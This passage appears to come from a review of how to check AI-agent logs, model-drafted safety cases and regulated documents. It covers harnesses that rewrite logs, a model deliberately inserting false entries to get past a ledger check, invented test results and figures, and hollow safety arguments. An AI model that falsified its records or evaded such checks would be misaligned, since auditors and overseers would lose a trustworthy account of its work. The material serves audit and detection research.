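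But the forger can replace h₃ as well. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite an entry and recompute every hash after it, which leaves the chain consistent. The forger could also delete the last entries, and the shorter chain would still be consistent. To catch either change, someone outside the forger's control must have kept a copy of the latest hash. Digital signatures on the entries would expose the rewriting if the forger doesn't have the key, but they wouldn't expose the deletion, because the remaining entries would still have valid signatures.

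Even then, the chain proves only that nobody has changed the log since the program wrote it. If the program wrote "0 tests failed" at 14:09 when three had failed, it computed h₂ from the false entry, and every later check of the chain will succeed.

A log can pass a hash-chain check and still be false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding tool, and making it write false logs. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

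The paper also examined 16 frameworks for building and running agents, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three had an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, in one case with a checksum, and the other thirteen had nothing comparable. Language models did most of the examination by reading the source code. A model from a second company agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other.

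Logs can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If a model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the message and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the message nor the rejection, so the log looks complete. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

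### Reading a log and checking it

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers notice when something is wrong with a log. They copied 115 logs and made one change to each copy, either removing an entry, rewriting one (for instance, turning a failed test into a passed one) or adding an event that never happened. Models and people then read the logs without knowing which were altered. The human verdict on each log is the majority of three readers from a group of 20.

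| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

The human panel missed nearly two-thirds of the altered logs. If only one log in ten were altered, about 29% of the logs the panel flagged would actually be altered. Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean logs. The panel members were volunteers the researchers knew, so professional auditors might do better. The researchers used only changes subtle enough that a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not pick out the altered one more often than by chance.

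The logs still helped identify what had gone wrong in a run. The three models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the log, and in 17% or less when they had only the final code. But when each model labeled the passages it relied on as evidence, the share it called corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points too high, because many of those passages contained only the agent's own account or did not exist in the log.

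A second record works much better than a careful reader. Any harness has to exchange messages with the model, and it has to run commands for the agent's work to have any effect. Dai and colleagues placed separate software at both points. It records every message to and from the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. The harness can't edit this second record, which they call the ledger. A program then makes two comparisons:

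- If the ledger contains a message that the log lacks, the harness left it out.
- If the log contains a message that the ledger lacks, the harness invented or rewrote it.

The strictest test used 84 runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The researchers fixed all the rules for comparison before the first run. The program found 64 of 66 alterations. It flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs for invented or rewritten messages. It flagged 15 for missing messages, but these were not false alarms, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from all 15.

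Harnesses legitimately write some text themselves, so the program needs a list of these exceptions for each log format. In an earlier test, it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean logs when it had only the exceptions that the researchers had named in advance. It flagged one after they read those logs and completed the list. The method is therefore likely to raise false alarms on a new harness until the list for that harness is complete.

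The method also held up fairly well when a model that knew the rules deliberately tried to insert false entries. All 65 attempts that used newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log succeeded. A one-line fix that lets each recorded message account for only one entry stopped every attempt in the next round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

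### What the second record cannot show

A harness can falsify what it sends to the model as well as what it writes to the log. Dai and colleagues built one that changed "failed" to "passed" in a test's output before sending it to the model, so the ledger's copy of the messages was also false. The ledger had also recorded the exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system to indicate success or failure. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

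The exit code reveals little else about the output. The ledger has no copy of a run's last output, because that output never goes back to the model. If the harness changed "212 passed, 2 skipped" to "214 passed", the exit code would probably be the same, and the ledger would not show the change. The ledger also can't be used to check the instructions that the harness itself writes.

Whoever runs the ledger could falsify it too. If a pump manufacturer operates both the harness and the ledger, a regulator still has to take the manufacturer's word. A copy held elsewhere helps. The company that provided GPT-5.5 had stored all 708 of the model's calls in the strictest test, and its copies matched the ledger exactly. Those copies cover the messages but not the commands or the files.

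The most important limitation of a ledger is that it can expose work that was never done, but not work that was done and proves nothing. If an agent runs a test whose only assertion is `assertTrue(true)`, the ledger will correctly record that the test ran and passed, and the log will match it, but the result will be no evidence that the pump works. An accurate record of a misleading search result, such as the 20 documents from 1920, doesn't make the result complete either. Someone still has to examine what the test or the search did.

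### The evidence that a claim needs

Whether a set of records is good enough depends on what somebody wants to prove with it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes settling this before anyone looks at the records. A claim is auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy that the agent had to follow, including its version
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
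3. the records that would settle it, and who writes each of them
4. the rule for reaching a verdict

The auditor's verdict on a claim is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Zhao illustrates this with an invented case in which a law firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The claim is too vague to check, so the auditor narrows it to emails with attachments sent in March. The policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment in advance through a separate authorization server. There are three records: the agent's log, the server's list of approvals and the log of the mail gateway, through which every external email passes.

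| What the records show | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|
| All three records agree, and a person approved the email before the agent sent it | It followed the policy |
| The agent's log contains a confirmation, but the server's complete list has no approval | It broke the policy |
| No surviving record contains an approval, but the server's list for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| The gateway delivered four emails, and the agent's signed, hash-chained log contains three | The fourth is undecidable, because a person may have used the agent's account |

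The confirmation in the second row came from the agent's own chat interface. It doesn't count as an approval, because the party under audit wrote it. This email alone contradicts the firm's claim about March. The lost list in the third row is a record-keeping fault, not a violation.

Supporting a claim is harder than contradicting it. Zhao proves this by comparing two histories. In the first, an agent sent only approved emails and logged them all. In the second, it also sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. The claim that every email was approved is true only in the first history, but the logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both. A verdict of "supported" would therefore sometimes be wrong. Signing the log or adding a hash chain doesn't help, because the missing email was never in it. The auditor needs a record that would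 have included the email, such as the gateway's log.

The sentence "all 214 tests passed" fails most of these requirements. An auditable claim would specify the pump software version, the list of tests and the period of the run. It would also require a record from a test server that the agent can't edit, and state in advance whether a skipped test counts as a pass. Zhao has not tried the method on real audits, so nobody knows how long it takes or how often auditors would reach the right verdict. The proof also assumes that the independent record is accurate, which a real auditor would have to check.

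### Comparing reports with each other

A reviewer often has only finished reports, without the log or a second record to check them against. If several reports come from the same source, comparing them can still reveal that nobody did the work.

The best-known recent case concerns Delve, a startup that sells software for meeting security standards. Its customers often want a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a company's security measures and gives an opinion on them. They show the report to their own customers, who want to know whether their data will be safe. In March 2026 an anonymous article (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*) accused the company of faking this process. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), describes the author as a former client.

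The accusations rest largely on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. DeepDelver searched the text of 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same awkward sentence about scanning devices in 493 of them. Later accounts broadened this claim. For example, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) describes 493 of the 494 as nearly identical. The search shows only that the reports shared certain sentences, but DeepDelver also alleges that clients supplied just a signature, a short description, a network diagram and an organization chart, and that the rest came from a template.

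Shared findings are stronger evidence of fabrication than shared wording, which is weak evidence by itself because honest auditors also use standard text. Of the reports, 259 were of a type that requires an auditor to test whether each security measure worked over a period of time. According to DeepDelver, all 259 stated that certain measures could not be tested because nothing had happened to trigger them. No company had reported a security incident, changed its key staff significantly or lost a customer. Every report also omitted the same word from its conclusion about incidents ("because there no security incidents").

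It would be remarkable if all of these reports were true. If each company had a 90% chance of losing no customers during its observation period, and the companies were independent, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be 0.9²⁵⁹, or about one in 700 billion. At 99% per company, it would be about 7%, so the strength of this evidence against the reports depends on how rarely such small companies lose customers. Each report is plausible by itself, so an auditor who read only one would have no reason to doubt that the company had lost no customers.

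The leaked reports were drafts, so they may have contained placeholder text that an auditor would later replace. But DeepDelver alleges that auditors signed the text unchanged, and that some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its systems. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve gave its clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place.

Delve disputes all of this. According to Inc., it attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. In a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance, it says it has "never signed an audit report", since independent auditors do that. Observatorio Global UDLAP reports that Delve later described the article as a mixture of fabricated claims and "cherry-picked screenshots", based on data that an attacker had stolen. Delve and the startup accelerator Y Combinator have parted ways. Chio wrote that the allegations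 remained unproven as of 21 May 2026.

The case is mainly about templates. DeepDelver complains that a product sold as AI contained practically no AI. A language model would make this kind of copying harder to detect because it could word each of the 494 reports differently, and a search for shared sentences would then find nothing. A reviewer would have to compare the substance of the reports, such as the risks listed, the number of items tested and the results.

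The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which oversees a system in which accounting firms review each other's work, now recommends comparisons of this sort. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert warning reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. The article doesn't mention Delve, but it expresses concern about accountants who rely too heavily on outside software.

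Reviewers should first ask whether the firm finished its audits in a reasonable time and adapted them to each client. If they see signs that it didn't, they may select several audits, often about five, led by different partners, and compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures suggest that the firm didn't consider each client's circumstances. If the reviewers conclude that it didn't, they will probably classify the audits as "nonconforming", which means they fall short of professional standards. The firm may then have to change its procedures or have outsiders examine its finished audits.

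## Safety cases, hazard analyses and regulated records drafted by models

A safety case is the hardest of these documents to check because it claims that a system will be acceptably safe in use, which no record can settle in advance. Logs are easier because they describe past events and can be compared with a second record. Even if every sentence in a safety case is true, its argument can fail because the evidence supports a slightly different claim or the writer left out a hazard.

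### A fragment with one hollow link

This fragment of a safety case for the infusion pump uses made-up numbers:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | If something blocks the line to the patient, the pump sounds an alarm within two minutes |
| Argument | A blockage makes the pressure in the line rise, and the pump sounds the alarm when the pressure reaches a fixed limit. Tests with a blocked line show how long this takes |
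| Evidence | In 50 tests at 100 ml per hour, the alarm sounded within 20 seconds every time |

Suppose somebody ran all 50 tests properly and an independent record confirms it. The checks described so far would reveal no fault, because the tests took place, they could have failed, the log is accurate, and the identifiers link the claim to the results.

An engineer can expose the problem by asking how the claim could still be false if the evidence is exactly right. For the pump's alarm, the answer depends on the flow rate. After a blockage, the pressure rises as the pump keeps pushing liquid into tubing that stretches. If the tubing takes in 0.5 ml before the pressure reaches the alarm limit, the delay is 0.5 ml divided by the flow rate. That is 18 seconds at 100 ml per hour, but a pump for pain relief may run at 1 ml per hour. The alarm then takes half an hour, so the test results, though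 real, don't support the claim for that patient.

The fragment also omits a hazard. When a nurse finds the kink and straightens the line, the 0.5 ml stored in the stretched tubing flows into the patient at once. At 1 ml per hour, that is half an hour's supply of the drug. A reader can't find this omission by looking up the fragment's claims or redoing its calculations. They have to know how pumps behave or work through the hazards independently.

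People make both mistakes too, but a model can write a fragment like this without any information about the pump flow rates the hospital will use.

### Tests that models could pass without judging an argument

By 2025, several research groups had proposed using models to write or criticize safety arguments. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025), two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, looked for evidence that this works. They found 14 publications on the subject, from workshop papers to theses. Seven proposed that models write arguments or parts of them, six that models look for defeaters (reasons an argument might fail), and four that models translate parts of an argument into a formal language. Some proposed more than one use.

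Only eight of the 14 works included a study of how well the method worked. Researchers quizzed the models in four of the works. One group asked 13 knowledge questions, such as how many kinds of element a common notation for arguments has, and set six small drafting tasks. The answers to the knowledge questions are in manuals available online, so a model could do well on such a quiz without being able to judge whether an argument holds.

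Six works tested whether a model could reproduce what people had already written. In one, a model looked for defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had listed. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples came from papers older than the models' training data, so the models may have memorized them. They add that the examples were small academic ones that left out most of what a real aircraft certification requires. They conclude that there was no evidence that models could do this for full safety arguments in any field.

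That conclusion dates from May 2025 and covers models that are now old. It also doesn't show that models lack the ability. But the objections concern how the tests were designed, so a higher score from a newer model on the same tests would not resolve them. Graydon and Lehman add that a fair test would compare the model with other aids as well as with unaided people. If models pick up common defeaters from published examples, a printed checklist of those defeaters might help an engineer just as much.

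They also give an example of how a standard form can hide a lack of substance. A Google search about safety cases for "PES", which presumably stood for programmable electronic systems, returned an AI summary that expanded the letters as "Personal Protective Equipment". The summary described claims, evidence and arguments in the usual terms, then recommended masks and gloves. This mistake is obvious, but it would be harder to spot if the summary had described another, similar electronic system.

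### Resemblance to a human safety case

A later test on a larger example has the same weakness. Apollo, open-source self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, has a component that predicts where nearby cars and pedestrians will go. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang first wrote a safety case for this component by hand, following a published method. It had 38 elements, including 15 claims and 5 pieces of evidence. They then had GPT-4o write five safety cases under each of two conditions and measured how closely these resembled their own.

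When the prompt included an example from another system, the argument template, and the descriptions and requirements that the researchers had prepared for their own case, similarity in meaning averaged 0.82 on a scale where 1 is identical. With only a short request, it averaged 0.21. This suggests that GPT-4o could arrange material that people had already worked out but could not supply it.

Neither score measures whether the argument is sound. Apollo's developers had not reviewed the case used for comparison. Two of the researchers had reviewed it themselves and given it an average rating of 1.28 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

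The handmade case has faults of its own, and a model that reproduced it perfectly would reproduce them too. To find ways the component could fail, the researchers combined each of its five functions with the word "wrongly", as in "wrongly predicts the future position of an obstacle". The resulting list omits correct predictions that arrive too late and predictions that never arrive. The researchers also assumed that the component had shown no erroneous behavior in operation, so they left the log of such behavior out of the argument. One requirement limits the average error in predicted positions to a millimeter, which seems impossible for a pedestrian.

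Comparing the text of two cases also ignores how their parts connect, and the fault in the blocked-line example is in a connection. Ikhwantri and Marijan compared the connections, using cases by people and by GPT-4o from two earlier collections. A program paired elements of each human case with elements of the model's case, then checked whether elements linked in one were also linked in the other. It matched 99% of the human elements in one collection and 75% in the other. The links matched much less well, with F1 scores of 0.18 and 0.50. They conclude that models capture the content of a safety case more reliably than its structure.

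The evidence about content is weaker than it appears. The pairing method sets no minimum similarity, so almost any element can serve as a partner if the model has written enough of them. In the second collection, the model's cases averaged 17 elements and the human ones 24, so the counts alone would provide partners for about 71% of the human elements. Average text similarity was only about 0.04 in one collection and 0.1 in the other.

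The evidence about links has problems too. It rests on only seven human cases, and the collections recorded no links for the model's cases, so the researchers had GPT-4o add them in a separate step. The study gives reason to check the links in a generated case closely, but it doesn't establish how often they are wrong.

Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained programs to tell whether a person or a model had written a case. The best were right on about 97% of 72 test cases, but 61 of those cases came from the model, so a program that always answered "model" would have been right 85% of the time. In the whole dataset, 39 of the 46 human-written cases came from a collection about drones that used a different format and contained no model-written cases, so the programs may simply have learned to recognize that collection. Even a perfect detector would not show whether a case's argument holds.

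### Hazard analysis by models

One way to find the hazards that a safety case has to address is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from MIT that asks how each command in a system could be unsafe. It considers four possibilities:

- The command doesn't come when the system needs it.
- It comes when it should not.
- It comes too early, too late or out of order.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon.

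The analyst then works out scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command or directly to a hazard. A system with only 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios, so engineers have good reason to want a model's help.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on an aircraft's wheel brakes, an example from the handbook for STPA, a hazard analysis method. The researchers gave GPT-4o a diagram of the controls and a list of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe commands and 50 scenarios. Annotators who knew STPA rated 39 of the unsafe commands and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful. Two earlier studies had found that about half or less of a model's output was correct.

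The ratings seem generous. The system being analyzed was an aircraft's brakes, but the list of hazards included several from other examples in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. The annotators rated all 22 correct and useful, including one about a satellite communication error that prevents the collection of scientific data. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these scenarios by arguing that a scenario may concern a hazard without involving a particular command. But they also define an incorrect scenario as one that doesn't pertain to the system or its environment, and the satellite scenario fits that definition.

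The output also contains at least one link with no basis. One of the first five unsafe commands is a failure to engage the automatic brakes. GPT-4o linked it to the hazard that aircraft come too close together in flight, but wheel brakes have no effect in the air.

A more basic limitation is that the ratings cover only what GPT-4o wrote. The researchers did not compare its output with a complete analysis to see which hazards were missing, so a list whose entries are all correct may still omit a hazard that could hurt someone.

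However, models can also find things that people missed. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also asked GPT-4o which hazards could lead to which losses in five examples from the handbook. It found every link that the handbook gives, and some of its extra links seem right. For instance, GPT-4o linked a bystander's unnecessary exposure to radiation with physical injury, but the handbook does not. This supports using a model to look for gaps in an analysis people have already done.

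An older technique, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), lists the ways each part of a system can fail and the consequences of each failure. Raeisdanaei and colleagues expect models to do better at STPA than at FMEA because STPA is more systematic, but they did not test FMEA. FMEA would need its own test because it requires knowledge of how particular parts fail, which a diagram of the controls doesn't contain.

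### Analyzing the tool that does the analysis

A tool that uses a model to find hazards can itself cause harm, for example by inventing a safety standard. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) therefore propose applying STPA to the tool. They treated the model, the automatic checks on its output and the engineer in charge as parts of one control system, and looked for unsafe commands among them. They found hazards such as an unlogged call to the model, a report issued with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. From this they derived 29 rules, of which 21 concern the content of an analysis and 8 concern the machinery around it, such as a requirement to log every call.

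Their tool also guards against omissions. Ordinary code, rather than the model, determines which kinds of unsafe command to consider. It creates an empty slot for each of the four possibilities for every command, and the model has to fill the slot or explain why that possibility doesn't apply. The model therefore can't silently skip "too late", which is missing from the handmade list for Apollo.

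The protection covers only the commands on the list of controllers and commands that the model itself draws up. A command missing from that list gets no slots. The tool also recorded "not applicable" as a fallback in eight slots where one model's answers broke off. An auditor can trace these entries, but someone who reads only the finished table could assume that the model had analyzed the eight cases and ruled them out.

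Different models also produced very different amounts of analysis with the same tool and rules. Across three systems, one of them an infusion pump, Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe commands per system, and GPT-4o listed 45. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but a reviewer who saw only GPT-4o's lists couldn't know that another model had listed about four times as many commands.

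Tetteh and colleagues tested the rules on 20 requests they had designed to provoke bad practice, such as made-up citations or missing categories. The 21 rules about content raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest left it almost unchanged at 1.05. The eight rules about machinery made no measurable difference, as expected, since single requests don't involve logging or the release of reports. Specific rules can therefore make a model follow good practice more often, but these scores aren't evidence that it finds more of the real hazards.

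The paper also reports a failed replication. In an early run, stronger rules seemed to make the tool mention more of the hazards in its own design. When the researchers repeated the experiment with fixed settings, the effect disappeared, and the version without rules mentioned the most hazards.

### The Purolea warning letter

Omissions have already caused trouble for Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small Michigan manufacturer that relied on AI for its paperwork. The company made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. According to *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), an FDA warning letter dated 2 April, the owner told inspectors in October 2025 that she had used AI agents to help the firm comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which set out how to make and check a product.

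The firm had sold its drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. US rules require this validation before distribution. When the inspectors pointed out the omission, the owner replied that she hadn't known about the requirement because, in the letter's wording, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

The violation cited in the letter is the firm's failure to review the agents' documents for accuracy and compliance. The letter identifies no false statement in those documents and does not allege that the agents invented test results. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear the output.

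The agents were not to blame for all of Purolea's problems. The inspectors also saw insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released drugs without testing them for microbes. A company like this might well have skipped process validation even without AI. But the agents gave it documents that looked like they came from a compliance program, and the owner relied on them.

The case also shows a limit of requiring a person to review everything. Someone who doesn't know that process validation is required can read every page carefully and find nothing wrong, because the fault is an omission. The reviewer needs a list of requirements from another source, or enough training to know them. The FDA advises the firm to hire a qualified consultant if it starts manufacturing again.

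### Drafting nuclear license applications

A commercial reactor in the United States needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the application includes a long safety analysis. To speed up this process, the Department of Energy (DOE) tested Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), Gordian produced a 208-page chapter in about a day, which would typically take a team four to six weeks. An expert reviewer found the chapter "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that others will revise. *AI Successfully Accelerates Nuclear License Application Process*, from the manufacturers' association NAM, quotes warmer praise for the chapter's "quality, rigor, and depth".

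Gordian's task was mainly to convert experts' preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into the form that the NRC expects. It also identified missing and inconsistent information in the sources, and the department counts this as an advantage over human drafting.

One of its weaknesses was distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. A reactor normally runs within its operating range and must not exceed its safety limits. A draft that confuses the two can attach a real number from a real source to the wrong claim.

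Idaho National Laboratory, which took part in that project, also published a more detailed evaluation of a different tool. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used pre-release Microsoft software running GPT-4o to draft one chapter for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in a test facility. The laboratory's safety analysts then reviewed the chapter.

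The draft contained material that belonged to other reactors, including descriptions of boric acid control and emergency core cooling, neither of which this design relies on for safety. It also gave a thermal output of 600 megawatts, although the facility can host reactors of at most 20 megawatts. Some passages summarized what a section should contain instead of providing the content, and the text included leftover prompts and conversations between agents.

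The researchers also had two newer models write one section from the same prompt:

| | Microsoft's tool with GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the building's leak rate (correct value: 5,500 cm³ per second) | 10,500 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Reactor protection system | General description | Not mentioned | Detailed description |
| Score for factual correctness (of 5) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
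| Average score on four criteria (of 5) | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

No source document contained the figure of 10,500, so it was invented. Newer models avoided this error, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks. GPT-5.2 also got full marks for factual correctness, but it lost points for completeness because its draft left out the system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Checking each statement in the draft against the sources would not have revealed this omission. The comparison covers only one section, so it can't establish how reliable either model is.

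The tool has a setting for how closely a passage must match the request before the model may use it. At a low setting, the draft included a secondary control center and decontamination facilities, which are common at nuclear sites but had no clear basis in this project's documents. At the strictest setting, the draft stayed close to its sources but omitted details such as wind and snow loads. With so few runs, this trade-off may not hold in general.

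The analysts estimated that the draft would save about half the time needed to write the chapter by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues later describe this saving as "demonstrated" and "validated", but nobody timed two teams writing the same chapter, one with the tool and one without it.

### Tying each statement to a source

Another team at the laboratory tried to make unsupported statements visible. Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, in *From Data to Evidence*, split a reactor's documents into passages and attached a record of the document, page and section to each. Their method then works as follows:

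1. A program searches for passages on each topic that the NRC's guidance requires, and warns the engineers about topics without enough evidence.
2. A model writes the section from those passages and has to cite one for every factual claim. Where it has no evidence, it inserts a marker that the information is not available.
3. A program compares each sentence with the passages and flags those that resemble none of them. A second model can then judge the flagged sentences.
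4. After the model has drafted all the sections, a program looks for quantities that have different values in different places.

In a test using a small research reactor at Idaho State University, the model drafted 47 sections in about 90 minutes and inserted 201 markers for missing information. The last step found three conflicts, including two different values for the reactor's power. The markers improve on ordinary drafting, in which a fluent person or model can easily write around missing information.

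The first draft nevertheless contained four critical factual errors and six unsupported claims about systems that the reactor doesn't have. One section said the fuel was highly enriched uranium, but the reactor uses low-enriched uranium. The search had returned NRC guidance for other kinds of reactor, so a false statement about this reactor could cite a real and authoritative document. The check in step 3 is unlikely to catch such an error, because the sentence closely resembles the passage it came from.

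The model made the six claims about nonexistent systems because engineers had not yet declared those systems absent from the reactor. When they declare a system absent, the tool inserts a fixed statement instead of asking the model to write one. After the team added the declarations and adjusted the searches, it redrafted nine sections and found no remaining unsupported claims.

Mandelli and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can't prevent a model from writing unsupported text and aim only to make the uncertainty visible. The safeguards do this well for topics on the NRC's list. But the method would neither search for nor insert a marker for a hazard that is peculiar to one reactor and missing from the list. Configuring the method also requires someone who knows the reactor well, and in this trial it took a second round of work.

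### Whether drafting can be separated from thinking

The energy department plans to have AI tools write the drafts so that experts can spend their time refining and reviewing them. Guerra and Khlaaf reject this division of labor in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. They argue that applicants write licensing documents because the people responsible for a reactor have to understand and control its risks, not because the purpose of licensing is to produce documents. Writing is how those people work out the trade-offs and establish why the design is safe. In their view, having a model supply the text takes away the opportunity to do that work.

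Both sides accept that models make mistakes and that experts must review the drafts. They disagree about whether engineers can hand over the drafting and still do the thinking it used to require. If they can, the experts' understanding is preserved in the source documents and the review, and the weeks saved would have gone to typing and formatting. Otherwise, the applicant may end up with an adequate document but engineers who understand their reactor less well.

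The department's demonstration is the most favorable case for separating drafting from analysis, because experts had analyzed the reactor before Gordian converted their work. Software also seems able to provide some of the useful side effects of drafting. A person who compiles a chapter by hand may notice that two sections give different values for the reactor's power, and Mandelli and colleagues' program detected such a mismatch too.

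The case is weaker when the analysis itself is missing. Sinha Roy and colleagues present it as an advantage that people without nuclear safety expertise produced the draft chapter. But those people could not be expected to recognize that boric acid control belonged to another type of reactor, and the specialists who did recognize it had not worked through the design to write about it. At Purolea, nobody seems to have done the analysis at any stage.

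Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that models will probably introduce mistakes, and that even a tiny mistake in licensing can be catastrophic. This point is less persuasive, because people make mistakes too, and none of these studies compares the error rates of people and models on the same document. People can also write a safety case without thinking it through, as the Nimrod safety case showed. But the critics' argument assumes only that people who write an analysis usually understand it better than people who review one.

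Graydon and Lehman share the critics' concern. They also doubt that automating "some typing" would save much, because they regard thinking as the hard part of a safety argument. The estimated saving of half the time could mean that much of the work on such a chapter is routine, or that the tool lets people skip thinking they would otherwise have done, and timesheets can't show which.

Researchers could compare writing a safety analysis with reviewing a model's draft by giving two groups of engineers the same unfamiliar system, with a hazard that no standard list mentions. One group would write the analysis, and the other would review and correct a model's draft that omits the hazard. The researchers would then compare how many engineers in each group found the hazard, and how well they could answer questions about the system without the document in front of them. Graydon and Lehman call for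 experimental study of how people perform when supervising a model, since this is a different task from writing. None of the studies of nuclear drafting measured this performance.

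## How reviewers can detect it

No reviewer has time to repeat all the work behind a long safety document, so the practical problem is choosing what to check. Five kinds of check cover most of the failures in invented and hollow documents. In rough order of cost, they are:

| Check | What it takes | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cited thing exist? | Seconds or minutes, often by program | Invented papers, clauses, packages and functions | Real sources that don't support the claim |
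| Does it say what the document claims? | Minutes to hours, and knowledge of the subject | Hollow citations, proofs of the wrong statement | A test report that fits the claim but describes no real test |
| Does the result recur when someone reruns the work? | A moment for a hash, weeks for some laboratory tests | Invented results, results from another version | Tests that pass whatever the product does |
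| Does a deliberately wrong case fail? | Hours, mostly spent thinking of good wrong cases | Empty tests, weak specifications | Faults unlike the cases that the reviewer tried |
| Can the author explain the document? | An hour or so of two people's time | Work that the author doesn't understand | Mistakes that the author sincerely believes |

The order of the checks isn't strict, since recomputing a hash is quicker than reading a journal article, but it makes sense to start with the quickest ones because one failure can end the review. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) analyzes a report sent to curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. The report included a faulty function, a debugger session, a crash and the contents of the processor's registers, all of which were made up. Searching the source code for the function's name would have shown that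 it didn't exist before anyone tried to reproduce the crash.

The blocked-line alarm in the pump's safety case shows why the time-consuming checks are still necessary. Its tests exist, give the same result when repeated, and fail, as they should, if a tester disables the pressure sensor. But they cover only one flow rate. A reviewer can find this fault by reading the tests carefully or by asking the engineer why they were run at 100 ml per hour.

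Reviewers can also ask what the author considered and left out, and what result would have changed the conclusion. These questions are useful for a person who is responsible for the document, but much less so for the model that drafted it, because the model can invent the answers too.

None of the first four checks can find an omission like the one at Purolea, because they all start from something in the document.

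### Detecting machine-written text

A program that detects machine-written text can't tell reviewers whether a document's rigor is fabricated. If an engineer ran 214 tests and asked a model to write them up, the report can be sound even though a machine wrote it. People also write unsound documents, such as the Nimrod safety case, which missed the key dangers.

Knowing that AI helped write a report may tell reviewers little about whether the report is correct. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that AI played some part in all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports curl had received in the preceding months. Some described real vulnerabilities, many described ordinary bugs, and a few were wrong. A perfect AI detector would have flagged every report, so it would not have helped the maintainers decide which ones to fix.

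When only some authors use language models, an AI-text detector could help a reviewer decide what to check first, since invented references are more common in papers that show more signs of AI use. It could also help enforce a rule that authors disclose their use of AI. It doesn't replace looking up the references in either case.

### How many items to check

Suppose that 5% of the items in a long document are invented and a reviewer checks 20 at random. Each item has a 95% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 20 are genuine is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The reviewer therefore has a 64% chance of finding at least one invented item. In general, if a share r of the items is invented, checking n of them finds at least one with a probability of

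`1 − (1 − r)ⁿ`

If 5% of the items in a very long document are invented, a reviewer has to check 59 randomly chosen items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one invented item. If only 1% are invented, the reviewer has to check 299. Three divided by the rate gives the approximate number of checks. A shorter document requires fewer checks. If it has 100 items and five are invented, 45 checks are enough for the same 95% chance.

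Even if 20 randomly chosen items all turn out to be genuine, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that less than about 14% of the document's items are invented.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every invented item in the sample. If the reviewer recognizes only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 20 falls from 64% to 40%, and the reviewer needs to check 119 items instead of 59. This matters most for hollow items, which are hard to judge even though they are easy to look up.

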